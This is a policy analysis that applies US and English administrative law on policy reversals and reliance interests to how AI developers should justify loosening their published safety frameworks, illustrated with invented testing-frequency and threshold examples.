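The agency does not have to convince a court that the new policy is better than the old one. The fourth requirement, that the agency believe the new policy is better, is easy to meet, because Scalia thought that deliberately making the change was enough to show this belief.

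In some cases the agency must give a more detailed justification than it would need for a brand-new policy. Scalia gave two examples. The new policy may rest on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or people may have come to rely on the old policy in serious ways. He reasoned that it would be arbitrary for the agency to ignore what it had previously found or what it had led people to do. A change of mind does not by itself require the extra detail.

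The FCC met this standard because it had openly acknowledged that it was breaking new ground, declared its earlier contrary rulings "no longer good law," and given rational reasons for the change. As for the missing evidence, Scalia pointed out that nobody could run a multiyear experiment in which some children hear indecent broadcasts and others hear none. In the seatbelt case, by contrast, the agency could readily have obtained data. A court may fault an agency for failing to gather evidence only if the agency could have obtained it.

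This distinction would often count against developers. A company that says it doesn't know whether a weaker safeguard will hold can usually find out by hiring people to attack the safeguard. But no company can measure the likelihood of the catastrophe itself, such as how often its model would help start a pandemic, so it has to predict, and a fair reviewer would have to allow that.

### Kennedy's and Breyer's opinions

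Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote in *Fox* but wrote separately. In his view, an agency that reverses an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations that led to it, and it can't disregard its own inconvenient past findings. He thought NHTSA had done this when it withdrew the airbag standard without addressing its earlier finding that airbags save lives. The FCC had based its old policy on its reading of a 1978 Supreme Court decision, not on facts it had found about broadcasting. Kennedy therefore found its explanation for the change adequate, though not a model.

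Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought an agency must answer the question "Why did you change?" He imagined an official deciding which side of the road people will drive on. Since one side is as good as the other, flipping a coin may be perfectly rational, but it would not be rational to flip it again 25 years later and make everyone switch.

Breyer accepted that an agency can sometimes say only that it now weighs the same considerations differently. But he thought the FCC had said too little about two important subjects. It had repeatedly tied its old policy to the First Amendment, yet it used only 28 words to explain why it was abandoning that reasoning. It also said nothing about small local stations. Broadcasters had told the FCC that bleeping equipment could cost up to $100,000, more than some of these stations could afford. Breyer feared that such stations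 would stop covering live events rather than risk a fine of up to $325,000.

He also noticed that most of the FCC's reasons were old. The FCC had known all along that swearwords are coarse and that children imitate what they hear, and it had adopted the exemption anyway. It now worried that broadcasters would exploit the exemption by airing expletives one at a time, but it gave no evidence that they had done so in the 25 years they had been able to.

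This part of the dissent is probably the most useful for someone reading a company's explanation. A reason that was just as true when the company made the commitment doesn't explain why the company is abandoning it now. Scalia's majority did not require agencies to answer this objection in every case, so an agency's explanation can be lawful without answering it. But readers have good grounds to be suspicious of an explanation that doesn't answer it.

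Breyer wanted courts to be especially vigilant with independent agencies like the FCC, because their commissioners had fixed terms and did not answer directly to voters. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) report in *Summer 2026 Update* that the Supreme Court has now overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of such agencies, which weakens this part of his argument. But the people who run AI companies don't answer to voters even indirectly, so Breyer's concern applies to them more strongly than it did to the FCC.

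### When a change counts as a change

Unlike NHTSA, which could hardly deny that it had withdrawn a rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied that it had changed its position. Whether it had was the main dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025).

To get the FDA's permission to sell a new product, an e-cigarette company must show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health." Before the 2020 application deadline, the FDA issued several guidance documents and gave presentations on what applicants should submit. In its first wave of decisions, it rejected 320 applicants' requests to sell about 1.2 million products. Two companies with dessert-, candy- and fruit-flavored liquids complained that the FDA had not done what it told them it would. A federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed and accused the FDA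 of a "regulatory switcheroo," as Howe reported in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for all nine justices, found that the FDA had mostly been consistent. He summarized the doctrine as asking whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it was aware of the change and offered good reasons for it. An agency changes its policy when it acts inconsistently with an earlier position, reverses its former view of the proper course, or disavows earlier decisions.

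The FDA's guidance on scientific evidence was so noncommittal that there was little in it to contradict. The FDA had told companies that they might not need randomized trials or long-term studies of particular users, and that other evidence could suffice if it was rigorous enough, but it never specified how rigorous. When it later rejected the companies' literature reviews and one company's customer survey as too weak, it was settling a question the guidance had left open. The FDA had also never explicitly told applicants to compare fruit and candy flavors with tobacco flavors. But it had stressed comparisons between products and warned that young people liked sweet flavors, so the U.S. Supreme Court regarded the requirement as a predictable outgrowth of the guidance.

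This part of the decision should worry anyone who wants to apply the doctrine to safety frameworks, many of which are already vague. An agency that never commits to anything definite has no reversal to explain. If a drafter borrows the doctrine unaltered, developers will have one more reason to keep their commitments vague.

The FDA did not defend its failure to evaluate companies' marketing plans, which were supposed to keep the products from attracting new smokers. It had called the plans "critical" to the companies' applications, then decided not to evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency." The FDA argued that this made no difference, because it had read nearly identical plans from other companies and turned those companies down too. Without deciding whether the mistake was harmless, the justices told the appeals court to reconsider, because it had been too quick to assume that almost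 any mistake requires a new decision. A court ordinarily sends a badly reasoned decision back to the agency, even when the agency will probably reach the same result, but it doesn't have to when the mistake clearly had no bearing on the outcome. The Court left open where the line between those two situations falls, and so how often a badly explained decision can stand.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the doctrine applies when an agency departs from guidance that was never binding. Voluntary safety frameworks aren't binding either, so a drafter who wants the duty to cover them should say so. Alito also restated the *Fox* test a little loosely. Scalia wrote that an agency need not "always" give a more detailed justification for a change, but added that sometimes it must. Alito left out "always," and he kept the point about reliance but didn't mention contradicted factual findings.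 He was probably condensing, since he cited *Fox* as good law and gave no sign of wanting to alter it, but government lawyers can now quote the shorter version.

Judges were still enforcing the doctrine in 2026. In June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026), a federal court in Washington held that the government could not overturn settled guidance on clean-energy tax credits with minimal explanation. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, Judge Harry Edwards of the appeals court in Washington has also considered how the doctrine fits with *Loper Bright*, in a case about the tax authorities sharing taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' general deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, an agency's reasons for adopting a new reading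 presumably matter less than whether the reading is correct. That should make little difference to a duty modeled on these cases, because a developer that loosens a framework will mostly give reasons about risk and evidence, not about what a statute means.

### Questions to ask of an explanation

A reader can ask the following questions about an agency's or a company's explanation for any change. The last question comes from a dissenting opinion, so an agency may leave it unanswered without breaking the law.

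| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the new policy depart from a position that the old one really took? | *Wages and White Lion*: the FDA's vague guidance left it little to contradict. |
| Does the explanation admit that this is a change? | *Fox*: the FCC openly disavowed its earlier rulings. |
| Does the law allow the new policy? | *Fox*: the statute must permit it. |
| Do the reasons follow from evidence that the reader can identify? | *State Farm*: the agency must connect the facts to its choice. |
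| Does the explanation deal with the obvious alternative, especially keeping the part that still works? | *State Farm*: NHTSA never discussed requiring airbags alone. |
| If the reason is uncertainty, does the explanation say what is known, and why the decision couldn't wait for better evidence? | *State Farm*, on detachable belts; *Fox* excuses only evidence that nobody could reasonably get. |
| Does it confront earlier findings that point the other way? | *Fox*, including Kennedy's concurrence. |
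| Does it take account of people who seriously relied on the old policy? | *Fox*. |
| Did the decision-maker look at everything it had promised to look at? | *Wages and White Lion*: the FDA skipped the marketing plans. |
| Did the decision-maker give these reasons at the time? | *State Farm*: the Court ignored reasons that lawyers supplied later. |
| What is different now from when the old policy began? | Breyer's dissent in *Fox*. |

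Here is an invented example. A developer's framework requires it to test a released model every month for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The developer chose a month because new software tools from outside programmers had once raised the model's score by 13 points in five weeks. The model now scores 46, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards at 70. The developer wants to test every three months instead, and it publishes this:

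> We now test once every three months. This change reflects our growing experience with evaluations and will let our teams focus on deeper, higher-quality testing.

A reader who doesn't look up the old version won't learn that the company used to test three times as often. The company gives no evidence, doesn't mention the 13-point jump that led it to choose monthly tests, and doesn't discuss any alternative. Its reason, that less frequent testing leaves more time for deeper testing, was already true when it promised monthly tests, so it doesn't explain the change.

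The company could have written this instead:

> From January we will test this model every three months instead of every month, so we may take longer to notice a dangerous improvement. We chose monthly tests because new tools once raised the model's score by 13 points in five weeks. In the 14 monthly tests since then, the score has never risen by more than 3 points over any three months. We can't be sure this will continue, so we will also run the tests within a week of learning about any new tool that substantially improves a similar model. We considered running only our automated tests every month, but those tests missed the 13-point jump. Two customers use our monthly results in their own security reviews, and we delayed the change until January to give them time to adjust.

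A court would probably accept this explanation from an agency, but the change may still be unwise. Because the company published its figures, a critic could calculate that if the score rose by 13 points every five weeks for three months, it would gain about 34 points and pass 70 before the next scheduled test. The company's only protection against that is its promise to test early when a new tool appears, and the critic might reasonably ask how the company expects to learn about the tool.

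## Whether loosening a rule should need more justification than adopting it

An explanation duty could require a developer to answer most of those questions when it tightens a safety framework as well as when it loosens one. For example, the developer could have to explain why it now tests a model every two weeks instead of every month, what evidence it has, and which alternatives it rejected. Whoever drafts the duty has to decide whether explanations for tightening are worth requiring, because that determines which changes trigger the duty and how much work each one takes.

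A drafter has three main options:

- An equal duty, under which the developer gives the same kind of explanation for every material change, whether it loosens or tightens.
- A loosening duty, under which the developer gives a fuller explanation for a loosening than for any other change.
- A contradiction duty, under which the developer gives a fuller explanation only if it contradicts facts it once relied on, or if people have seriously relied on the old commitment.

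California's SB 53 requires the same light justification whether a developer loosens or tightens its commitments. Federal courts require agencies to explain more when a new policy contradicts their earlier factual findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires more justification when nuclear companies loosen some of the plans they write.

### Why American courts ignore direction

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision, Justice White conceded that an agency may find it easier to justify removing a rule than adding one, because removal may cost less. But he wrote that the direction of the change "does not alter the standard of judicial review." If Congress had created any presumption, he thought, it was against "changes in current policy" that the record doesn't justify, not against safety regulation. A settled policy reflects the agency's informed judgment about how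 to carry out the law, so there is some reason to expect keeping it will work best.

Some appeals courts applied stricter review to reversals of every kind. In 1982, the appeals court in Washington wrote that its review was "heightened somewhat" when an agency changed its policy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Fox*. Justice Scalia pointed out that White had compared withdrawing a rule with never acting, not with adopting a rule. Vester (2025) still describes a rise in heightened scrutiny in the lower courts since 2020.

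Most scholars who write about this discuss change in general. *Administrative Change* (Kozel and Pojanowski, 2011) describes both sides. Ronald Levin defended giving agencies latitude, partly because elections should have consequences and partly because rules otherwise become hard to change. Thomas Merrill had earlier proposed requiring more explanation from an agency that reverses its own longstanding precedent. Jonathan Adler, in *Holy F-Word, Batman* (The Volokh Conspiracy), wanted agencies to give reasons for both the change and the new policy, and doubted that this would burden them much. *Regulatory U-Turns* (Legal Planet, 2018) similarly argues that courts need not raise the burden of proof but should closely examine why the agency rejected its previous policy.

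A drafter can use that distinction. A fuller explanation can cover more subjects without having to be more convincing on each one.

### Whether deregulation deserves easier treatment

Fewer writers have argued about whether it should matter if a change loosens or tightens a rule. In 1985 Merrick Garland, later a federal judge, wrote that an agency needs at least as good a basis for revoking a rule as it had for issuing it, according to Hot Air's *How Merrick Garland could torment Trump* (2017). Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* argues instead that loosening should need less justification. Its reasons are that an agency stops coercing the public when it deregulates, and that agencies may regulate too much because regulating benefits them.

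The Trump administration put a version of this into practice in October 2025 with *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo from OMB, the White House budget office. White House review of a rule can ordinarily take 90 days. The memo set a presumptive limit of 28 days for loosenings that rest on a factual record, and told agencies to presume that loosenings don't require the usual separate consultations with states and tribes. One of its reasons was that agencies adopt rules based on predictions, which experience may later prove wrong. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism* replies that loosening a rule can also reduce people's freedom. If a power plant may pollute more, people with asthma may have to stay indoors.

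The argument for easier treatment fails when the rule-maker is an AI company. A company that loosens its own framework frees only itself and may expose outsiders to more risk. Suspicion about self-interest is also a reason to scrutinize loosening more closely, because a company usually gains from having fewer restrictions on its products.

Walters (2020), in *Symmetry's Mandate*, argues for treating both directions alike. Writing about how agencies interpret statutes, he compares regulating more than Congress wanted to a false positive and regulating less than it wanted to a false negative. He sees no neutral reason to excuse one error more readily than the other, and he worries that judges who do so will favor the errors that suit their politics. But he allows for an exception if Congress indicates which error it considers worse. A legislature that passes a law against catastrophic AI risk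 could do this by requiring a fuller explanation for loosening a rule than for adopting one.

### Reasons to be stricter about loosening

Some harms from loosening a framework would be permanent. If a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, it can't recall the copies, whereas if it delays the model and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it can still release it later. Other loosenings can be reversed. A company that moves from monthly to quarterly tests can move back, provided nothing terrible happens in between. Tightening can do lasting harm too. A filter that blocks questions about software flaws will also block some of the people trying to repair them, and attackers may exploit the flaws before they are fixed. So the case for requiring more justification to loosen a rule is strong when the change could expose the public to a catastrophe,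 and weak when a company is only trimming its staff training.

The company's financial interest is a better reason to treat loosening and tightening differently, because almost every loosening serves that interest. When a company tightens a commitment in a way that will delay a product, it pays for the change itself, which is some evidence that it believes in the change. It could also tighten for show, for example by promising to pause at a level of danger that no model will reach for years, but outsiders lose little if it explains an empty promise only briefly.

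It is especially hard to tell whether a company is correcting a safety rule or retreating from it when it weakens the rule just before its next model would have triggered it. The timing looks terrible but proves little by itself, because a company learns most about a risk as its models get close to it, so an honest company might make the change then too. The timing does, however, leave everyone else almost no time to object. Requiring a fuller explanation can make executives publish test results that others can check, along with their reasons for not making the change earlier or later, though it can't reveal what they were thinking.

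### What a heavier duty could break

Requiring companies to justify loosening their safety commitments can reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every 30 days, another promises to test them "regularly," and both later cut back to once a year. The first owes a full explanation, while the second can claim that it still tests regularly and owes none. The first company then has a reason to promise less next time.

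The NRC has less of this problem because it doesn't let companies choose how much to promise. For example, a company that ships radioactive material needs an approved quality assurance program, its plan for making sure it does its safety work properly. Before reducing a commitment in the program, the company must identify the change, give the reason, explain why the revised program would still satisfy the regulations, and get the NRC's approval. It can make other changes without asking. If a company wrote a vague program to avoid having to justify reductions, the NRC might not approve it.

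No American regulator approves AI safety frameworks in this way, so a drafter who wants a duty to justify loosening should also set a minimum level of detail. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is a start. A drafter could also reasonably reward precision by allowing a short explanation when a company stated in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a threshold and then published that evidence. California already requires companies to describe any criteria that trigger updates.

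Requiring more justification for loosening a rule could also keep mistaken rules in place, and nuclear power provides some evidence of this. Plant operators complained that after the NRC issued a strict interpretation in 1998, companies held back changes to their emergency plans because they thought every change needed approval. The industry had also petitioned in 1995 for permission to make more changes to quality assurance programs without approval. Nearly four years later, the NRC (1999) issued a rule that classed six types of change as routine.

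These complaints came from an industry with an interest in lighter regulation, and they were mostly about waiting for permission. Writing an explanation should take a company days if it already has the evidence. If it has no evidence, the duty to explain will slow it down, and probably should. Drafters should make an exception for emergencies. If a required test turns out to leak dangerous information, for example, the company should be able to suspend that commitment at once and explain why within a few days.

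Finally, a costly safeguard may be worse than the one that would replace it. Imagine that ten employees read flagged conversations and catch 60 percent of the dangerous ones, and that a new automated system catches 85 percent. Replacing the readers is a loosening, since the company would stop doing something it promised to do, but the company could defend the change in two sentences. The case is harder if nobody has measured either safeguard. If the company has to prove that the new one is better, it will have to keep the old one merely because it came first. A fairer rule would require the company to compare the two, give evidence about both where it can get it, and state what it doesn't know.

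### Why the courts' approach would catch too little

A contradiction duty avoids several of these problems. The developer owes extra detail only when it has something specific to answer, so an ordinary correction still takes little work. The duty works reasonably well for agencies because they publish a statement of basis and purpose with each rule, which lets readers compare the old findings with the new ones.

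Developers often publish a commitment without the findings behind it. If a company never explained why it chose a threshold of 70, it can switch to 85 without contradicting any published finding. A duty to justify contradicting earlier findings would give companies one more reason to keep their evidence private. A drafter could require companies to state the factual basis for each important commitment when they make it, but that wouldn't cover commitments they have already published.

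The best arrangement is probably to require a brief explanation of what changed and why for every substantive change, and a full explanation only when a developer loosens a safeguard. The full explanation would include any earlier findings that weigh against the change. Developers could then still tighten a safeguard within a day. Requiring the full explanation for every substantive change would be simpler, since nobody would have to classify changes as tightening or loosening, but it would discourage companies from adding safeguards quickly.

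### Sorting changes that do both

The mixture works only if someone can tell which changes loosen a framework, and one edit can loosen it in one respect while tightening it in another. All four examples are invented.

| The change | How it loosens | How it tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards used to apply when a model scored 70 percent on a written virology test. Now they apply when it helps novices complete a laboratory task. | A model that scores 75 percent but gives no help in the laboratory no longer needs them. | A model that scores 60 percent but does help in the laboratory now needs them. |
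| The company replaces automated tests every two months with expert-led tests every six months. | A dangerous improvement could go unnoticed for four months longer. | Experts may find abilities that the automated tests miss. |
| The company used to require two employees to approve any copying of model weights. Now it promises to keep the weights safe from well-funded criminals. | One employee may now copy the weights alone. | The company must stop attacks that two-person approval would not have stopped. |
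| The company replaces a filter on questions about making pathogens with a monthly report on how many users ask them. | Users can now get answers. | The public learns about misuse that the company used to keep to itself. |

Adding up the two columns to see which is larger may not give a clear answer. The White House does something like this with federal rules. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, defines a deregulatory action as one whose total costs are below zero, and tells agencies to consult his office about doubtful cases. Agencies can at least do that sum in dollars, but the American Action Forum's *2025* still lists 16 of the 67 final rules that discussed the order that year as "Not Applicable/Ambiguous."

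The White House definitions are also lopsided. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains that a new burden generally counts only if it is significant, while a cost saving of any size counts as deregulation. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025, or 129 for every regulatory one. That ratio must be partly due to how the office counts. An AI company that set its own definitions could skew its count in a similar way.

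Catastrophic risk has no common unit like the dollar, so a drafter shouldn't let companies offset one effect against another. The NRC's rules suggest two other tests. For quality assurance programs, a company checks the text to see whether the change reduces a commitment. For emergency plans, it checks whether the change causes a "reduction in effectiveness", meaning the plant would be less able to respond to a radiological emergency. Effectiveness matters more, but it is harder to check than the text, and people can argue about it for months.

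A drafter could use both, looking at the text to decide whether the duty applies and making effectiveness the main subject of the explanation. A change would count as a loosening if the developer may now do something the old version forbade, or skip something it required, whatever else the developer added. All four examples are loosenings on this test, but they are not equally hard to defend. For the new virology threshold, the company could run both the old and new tests on its last eight models. If six would have needed stronger safeguards under the old test and only two under the new one, readers would know roughly how much the threshold had been relaxed, and the company could explain why the other four models were harmless. The promise about criminals would be much harder to defend, because an outsider can check whether two people approved a copy but can't easily check whether the weights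 are safe. The monthly report would also be hard to defend, because it wouldn't stop anyone from getting an answer.

The text test doesn't cover a company that keeps the wording of a commitment but announces that it means something new. Kozel and Pojanowski propose that courts defer to an agency that changes policy after weighing evidence, but not to one that suddenly finds a new meaning in the same legal text. A drafter could similarly treat a narrower reading of a commitment as a loosening.

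The developer will have to classify each change first, since nobody else knows about it yet, but its classification shouldn't be final. It could publish a line or two about every edit it considers neutral, and a regulator or auditor could then reclassify the edit and require the full explanation. Nuclear companies already do something similar when they change an emergency plan: they must send the NRC the change and a summary of their analysis within 30 days of putting it into effect. But a proposal in the NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* would drop the effectiveness test, let plants make every change without prior approval, and have them keep the paperwork for inspectors.

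Companies shouldn't have to classify trivial edits such as a corrected comma, so a drafter will want a list of exempt edits. The NRC's *Quality assurance program change* has such a list for the Department of Energy, which covers spelling, punctuation and editorial items along with "administrative improvements and clarifications." An AI drafter should leave out "clarifications," because OpenAI could have used that word to describe adding "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

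## People who relied on the old rule or promise

A developer may have evidence to justify weakening a safety commitment and still hurt people who made plans around the old one. An engineer may have turned down a better-paid job because a company promised to pause its research at a certain level of danger. A hospital may have chosen the company's model because the company promised to run certain tests. Lawyers call what these people stand to lose their reliance interests.

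American courts require an agency to consider reliance interests before it changes a policy, but an agency with good reasons can still change a policy that people relied on. English courts sometimes go further and hold a public body to its promise.

### Overtime pay at car dealerships

Service advisors at car dealerships recommend and sell repairs to customers who bring in their cars. Federal law requires overtime pay for many employees who work more than 40 hours a week, but it exempts any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" who mainly sells or services cars at a dealership. The parties in the Supreme Court case *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) disputed whether that exemption covers service advisors.

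The Department of Labor repeatedly changed its position on whether service advisors were exempt from overtime pay. In 1970 it decided that they were not. After courts disagreed, it announced in 1978 that they could be, and it confirmed this in its enforcement handbook in 1987. In 2008 it proposed to write the exemption into its regulations, but in 2011 it ended that rulemaking by adopting the opposite rule, which meant that dealers owed service advisors overtime.

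By the time the Labor Department changed its position in 2011, car dealers had spent 33 years setting pay on the assumption that they didn't owe service advisors overtime. Five current and former advisors at a Mercedes-Benz dealership in the Los Angeles area sued under the new rule. They said the dealership required them to work 11-hour days at least five days a week and paid them only commissions.

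The national dealers' association had told the department that the industry relied on the exemption. The department acknowledged the comment but hardly answered it, writing that it had carefully considered all the comments, that the statute "does not include such positions," and that its reading was reasonable. It never explained why the law should exempt people who sell cars but not people who sell repairs.

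Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that such a short explanation might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of reliance. Dealers might have to redesign their pay systems, and some could owe back pay. The Court held that the rule could not carry the force of law and told the appeals court to interpret the statute without deferring to the department. When the case returned in 2018, the Court ruled 5–4 that service advisors are exempt.

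Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added in 2016 that reliance "does not overwhelm good reasons for a policy change." The department could have decided that overtime pay was worth the disruption to dealers, as long as it explained why.

### The rescission of DACA

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) with a three-page memo. Under DACA, people without legal status who had come to the United States as children could ask the government not to deport them for two years at a time. Those approved could also apply for permission to work and became eligible for Social Security and Medicare. About 700,000 people took part.

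The department later planned a similar program for 4.3 million parents, but Texas and other states blocked it in court. In September 2017 the attorney general advised Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, that DACA had the same legal defects as the parents' program. She ended DACA the next day. Participants whose protection was due to expire within six months could renew it once more, and everyone else would lose protection when their current term ended.

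In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court first had to decide whether it could review the rescission of DACA at all. Judges generally leave it to officials to decide when not to enforce a law, and the government argued that ending a policy of nonenforcement was no different. The Court disagreed because under DACA officials also took applications, reviewed them through a standard process and sent out formal approvals that made people eligible for benefits.

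By five votes to four, the Court then found the rescission arbitrary for two reasons. The first was that Duke had overlooked a narrower option. The judges who blocked the parents' program had objected to its benefits, such as work permits, but had not disturbed the government's power to decide whom to deport. Duke could therefore have ended DACA's benefits and kept its protection from deportation, but her memo did not discuss that option. Chief Justice John Roberts compared this with NHTSA's mistake in *State Farm*, when the agency found fault with automatic seatbelts and abandoned airbags as well. The government argued that the department could reasonably see DACA's two parts as linked. Roberts answered "Perhaps," but said this didn't show that anyone had considered separating them.

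The second reason was that Duke had ignored people's reliance on DACA. The program's defenders told the Court that participants had enrolled in degree programs, started businesses, bought homes and had children because of it. Participants had 200,000 children who were American citizens. A group of businesses estimated that hiring and training replacements for the participants would cost employers $6.3 billion, and state and local governments could lose up to $1.25 billion a year in taxes.

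The government replied that nobody had a legal right to rely on DACA, because the 2012 memo conferred no "substantive rights" and granted protection for only two years at a time. Roberts accepted that these limits might weaken people's claims. But the department had to decide by how much, and it had never addressed the question. It could have concluded that people shouldn't have relied on such a provisional program, or that other concerns mattered more.

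He also described some ways the department could have softened the change. It could have offered longer renewals, or let people finish a degree, their military service or a course of medical treatment. It could have told immigration officers to give weight to reliance in individual cases. Duke had already allowed some renewals, but only to deal with administrative complications. The department didn't have to adopt any of these measures. It did have to do the following:

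1. Find out whether people had relied on the old policy.
2. Decide whether their reliance was significant.
3. Weigh it against the reasons for the change, and consider whether to make the change less disruptive.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought DACA had been unlawful from the start, so the government needed no further reason to end it. Roberts answered that a program's illegality doesn't settle how to wind it down.

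### The memo that came nine months late

The department had tried to improve its explanation during the lawsuits. A court in Washington found Duke's reasons inadequate but gave the department 90 days to explain them better. Kirstjen Nielsen, who had succeeded Duke, could leave Duke's decision in place and elaborate on it, or make a new decision for any reasons she liked if she followed the procedure for new decisions. She chose to elaborate, and published a second memo in June 2018.

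Duke's only reason had been that DACA was illegal. Nielsen repeated it and added that DACA was at least legally doubtful, which she thought was reason enough to end it. She also gave policy reasons, such as preferring that Congress settle the matter. The Supreme Court refused to consider her additions because they were post hoc rationalizations, meaning reasons given after a decision that were not the basis for it. An agency may explain its original reason more fully, but it may not add new ones without making a new decision.

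Justice Kavanaugh objected that this rule should stop only lawyers from inventing reasons in court, not the official in charge of the policy. He thought requiring Nielsen to issue a fresh decision would be a pointless formality. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." Nielsen gave her reasons after three courts had found flaws in the first explanation. If officials could keep adding reasons, their critics would never know which ones to answer.

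An AI company could easily do what Nielsen did. It might loosen a commitment in March, explain the change in one vague sentence, and then publish three much better reasons in June after critics complain. A rule modeled on *Regents* would let the company use the June reasons only if it made the decision again, with whatever notice and approval a new decision requires.

### Limits on reliance claims

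In *Turning Square Corners*, Vester divides the people an agency can affect into those it regulates, those it benefits directly, and those who benefit indirectly when it regulates or helps someone else. DACA participants' employers and families are in the last group. According to Vester, the Supreme Court had never required an agency to consider that group's reliance before the DACA case. Almost everyone who relies on an AI company's safety framework is also an indirect beneficiary.

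Vester read the published decisions that cited *Regents* through January 2024 and found four limits on claims by people who relied on an agency's old rule. Their interest must be concrete, meaning they have invested money or have property at stake. It must also be substantial, shared by many people, and foreseeable to the agency when it changed course. For example, one appeals court protected unions that had bargained with employers on the assumption that the law would stay the same.

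Courts don't always apply these limits strictly. In 2021 Texas persuaded an appeals court that the Biden administration had ignored the state's reliance on a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds. Vester thinks Texas had a plausible claim, but faults the judges for never asking which spending plans depended on the policy. They also overlooked the administration's lengthy discussion of the state's reliance. *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (2026) warns that without more guidance from the Supreme Court, judges could use reliance to block policies they dislike. The paper adds that it is still unclear who may claim reliance and how far an agency must consider it.

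The Supreme Court has given a little guidance since *Regents*. In its 2025 e-cigarette decision, the Court held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest,'" according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). The Court also noted in a footnote that DACA was an unusual policy statement because its application process worked much like a series of individual rulings. Government lawyers can therefore argue that *Regents* doesn't protect people who relied on ordinary guidance.

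That argument is attractive in theory but can be harsh on people without lawyers. Price points out in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that federal policies on marijuana and immigration effectively invited many people with little legal knowledge to take serious risks based on nonbinding assurances. Someone who reads a company's safety framework, such as a job applicant, could be in a similar position because they may not know, as the company's lawyers do, how easily the company can change it.

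Reliance also mattered in the June 2026 court ruling on clean-energy tax credits. Earlier guidance had let wind and solar developers show that they had begun construction by spending 5 percent of a project's cost, which helped them qualify for the credits. The Internal Revenue Service took that option away from most of them in a 2025 notice. Bloomberg Tax reports that taxpayers had built projects, financing and contracts around the old guidance. According to the tax blog post *DC District Court Vacates IRS Notice* (2026), the agency had received clear warnings about this reliance before it acted but still failed to justify the change, so the court vacated the notice.

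The Department of Labor had also received a warning before it lost in *Encino*. An agency that knows people relied on its old policy and doesn't address that reliance is in a much worse position than one that considers it and goes ahead. Kozel and Pojanowski don't think it is destabilizing for new officials to revise old policy judgments, as long as they acknowledge the change and consider who relied on the old policy.

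### When a public body must keep its promise

English courts protect "legitimate expectations", which a public body can create by making a promise or following a regular practice. Some of these expectations are procedural. In a 1983 Hong Kong case, the government had promised to interview illegal immigrants from Macau individually and consider each case on its merits. It then ordered one of them, Ng Yuen Shiu, to leave without letting him make his case. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, held the government to its promise of a hearing, though the government could still deport him afterward.

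A substantive expectation concerns the outcome itself, and the leading case is *Coughlan* (1999). Pamela Coughlan had been severely disabled since a road accident in 1971. In 1993 a health authority persuaded her and seven other patients to move from a hospital to Mardon House, a purpose-built facility in Exeter, by promising they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority's successor decided to close Mardon House because it cost too much to run.

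The Court of Appeal ruled that closing Coughlan's home would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The judges explained that a public body sometimes only has to bear its old policy in mind, as in American law, and sometimes has to follow a procedure it promised, such as consulting people. But in a few cases, a court will itself weigh the unfairness of breaking a promise against the public interest in breaking it. Coughlan won partly because the authority had made a specific promise to a small number of people about something extremely important to them. Keeping the promise would cost the authority money but wouldn't stop it from meeting its other legal duties, and the authority had not offered her an equivalent home.

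*Paponette* (2010) settled that once people prove the government made a clear promise, the government must show what public interest justified breaking it. In the 1990s Trinidad and Tobago's government wanted a group of minibus operators to move to a new terminal that belonged to the state bus company, their competitor. The operators agreed after a minister assured them that the bus company would not control them. The government later gave the company power over the terminal, and the operators had to get its permission and pay it a fee. The government offered the Privy Council no evidence about its reasons, so it lost.

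The protection is weaker when a promise involves national politics. Loyalist gunmen murdered Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989, with help from people working for the state. In 2004 the British government promised a public inquiry. In 2011 a new government decided to have a lawyer review the documents instead, partly because earlier inquiries had been slow and expensive. Finucane's widow, Geraldine, took the case to the UK Supreme Court, which agreed in 2019 that the government had made her a clear promise. She didn't have to prove that relying on it had caused her any further loss. But the judges allowed the government to break the promise because it had acted in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. She won a separate ruling that the state had still not investigated the murder properly, and in 2024 another government announced a public inquiry.

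Put together, these cases lead a court through roughly four steps:

1. *Was there a clear promise?* The person who wants to enforce it must show that it was unambiguous and had no relevant qualification. A consistent practice can sometimes take its place.
2. *Was the expectation legitimate?* The public body must have had the legal power to keep the promise, and the person must not have obtained it by hiding something important. Having relied on it helps but isn't essential.
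3. *Is there an overriding public interest?* The public body must identify one and support it with evidence.
4. *Is breaking the promise proportionate?* The court asks whether the public body could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way, and whether the aim is worth the harm. It gives more leeway to decisions about broad policy than to decisions about a few people.

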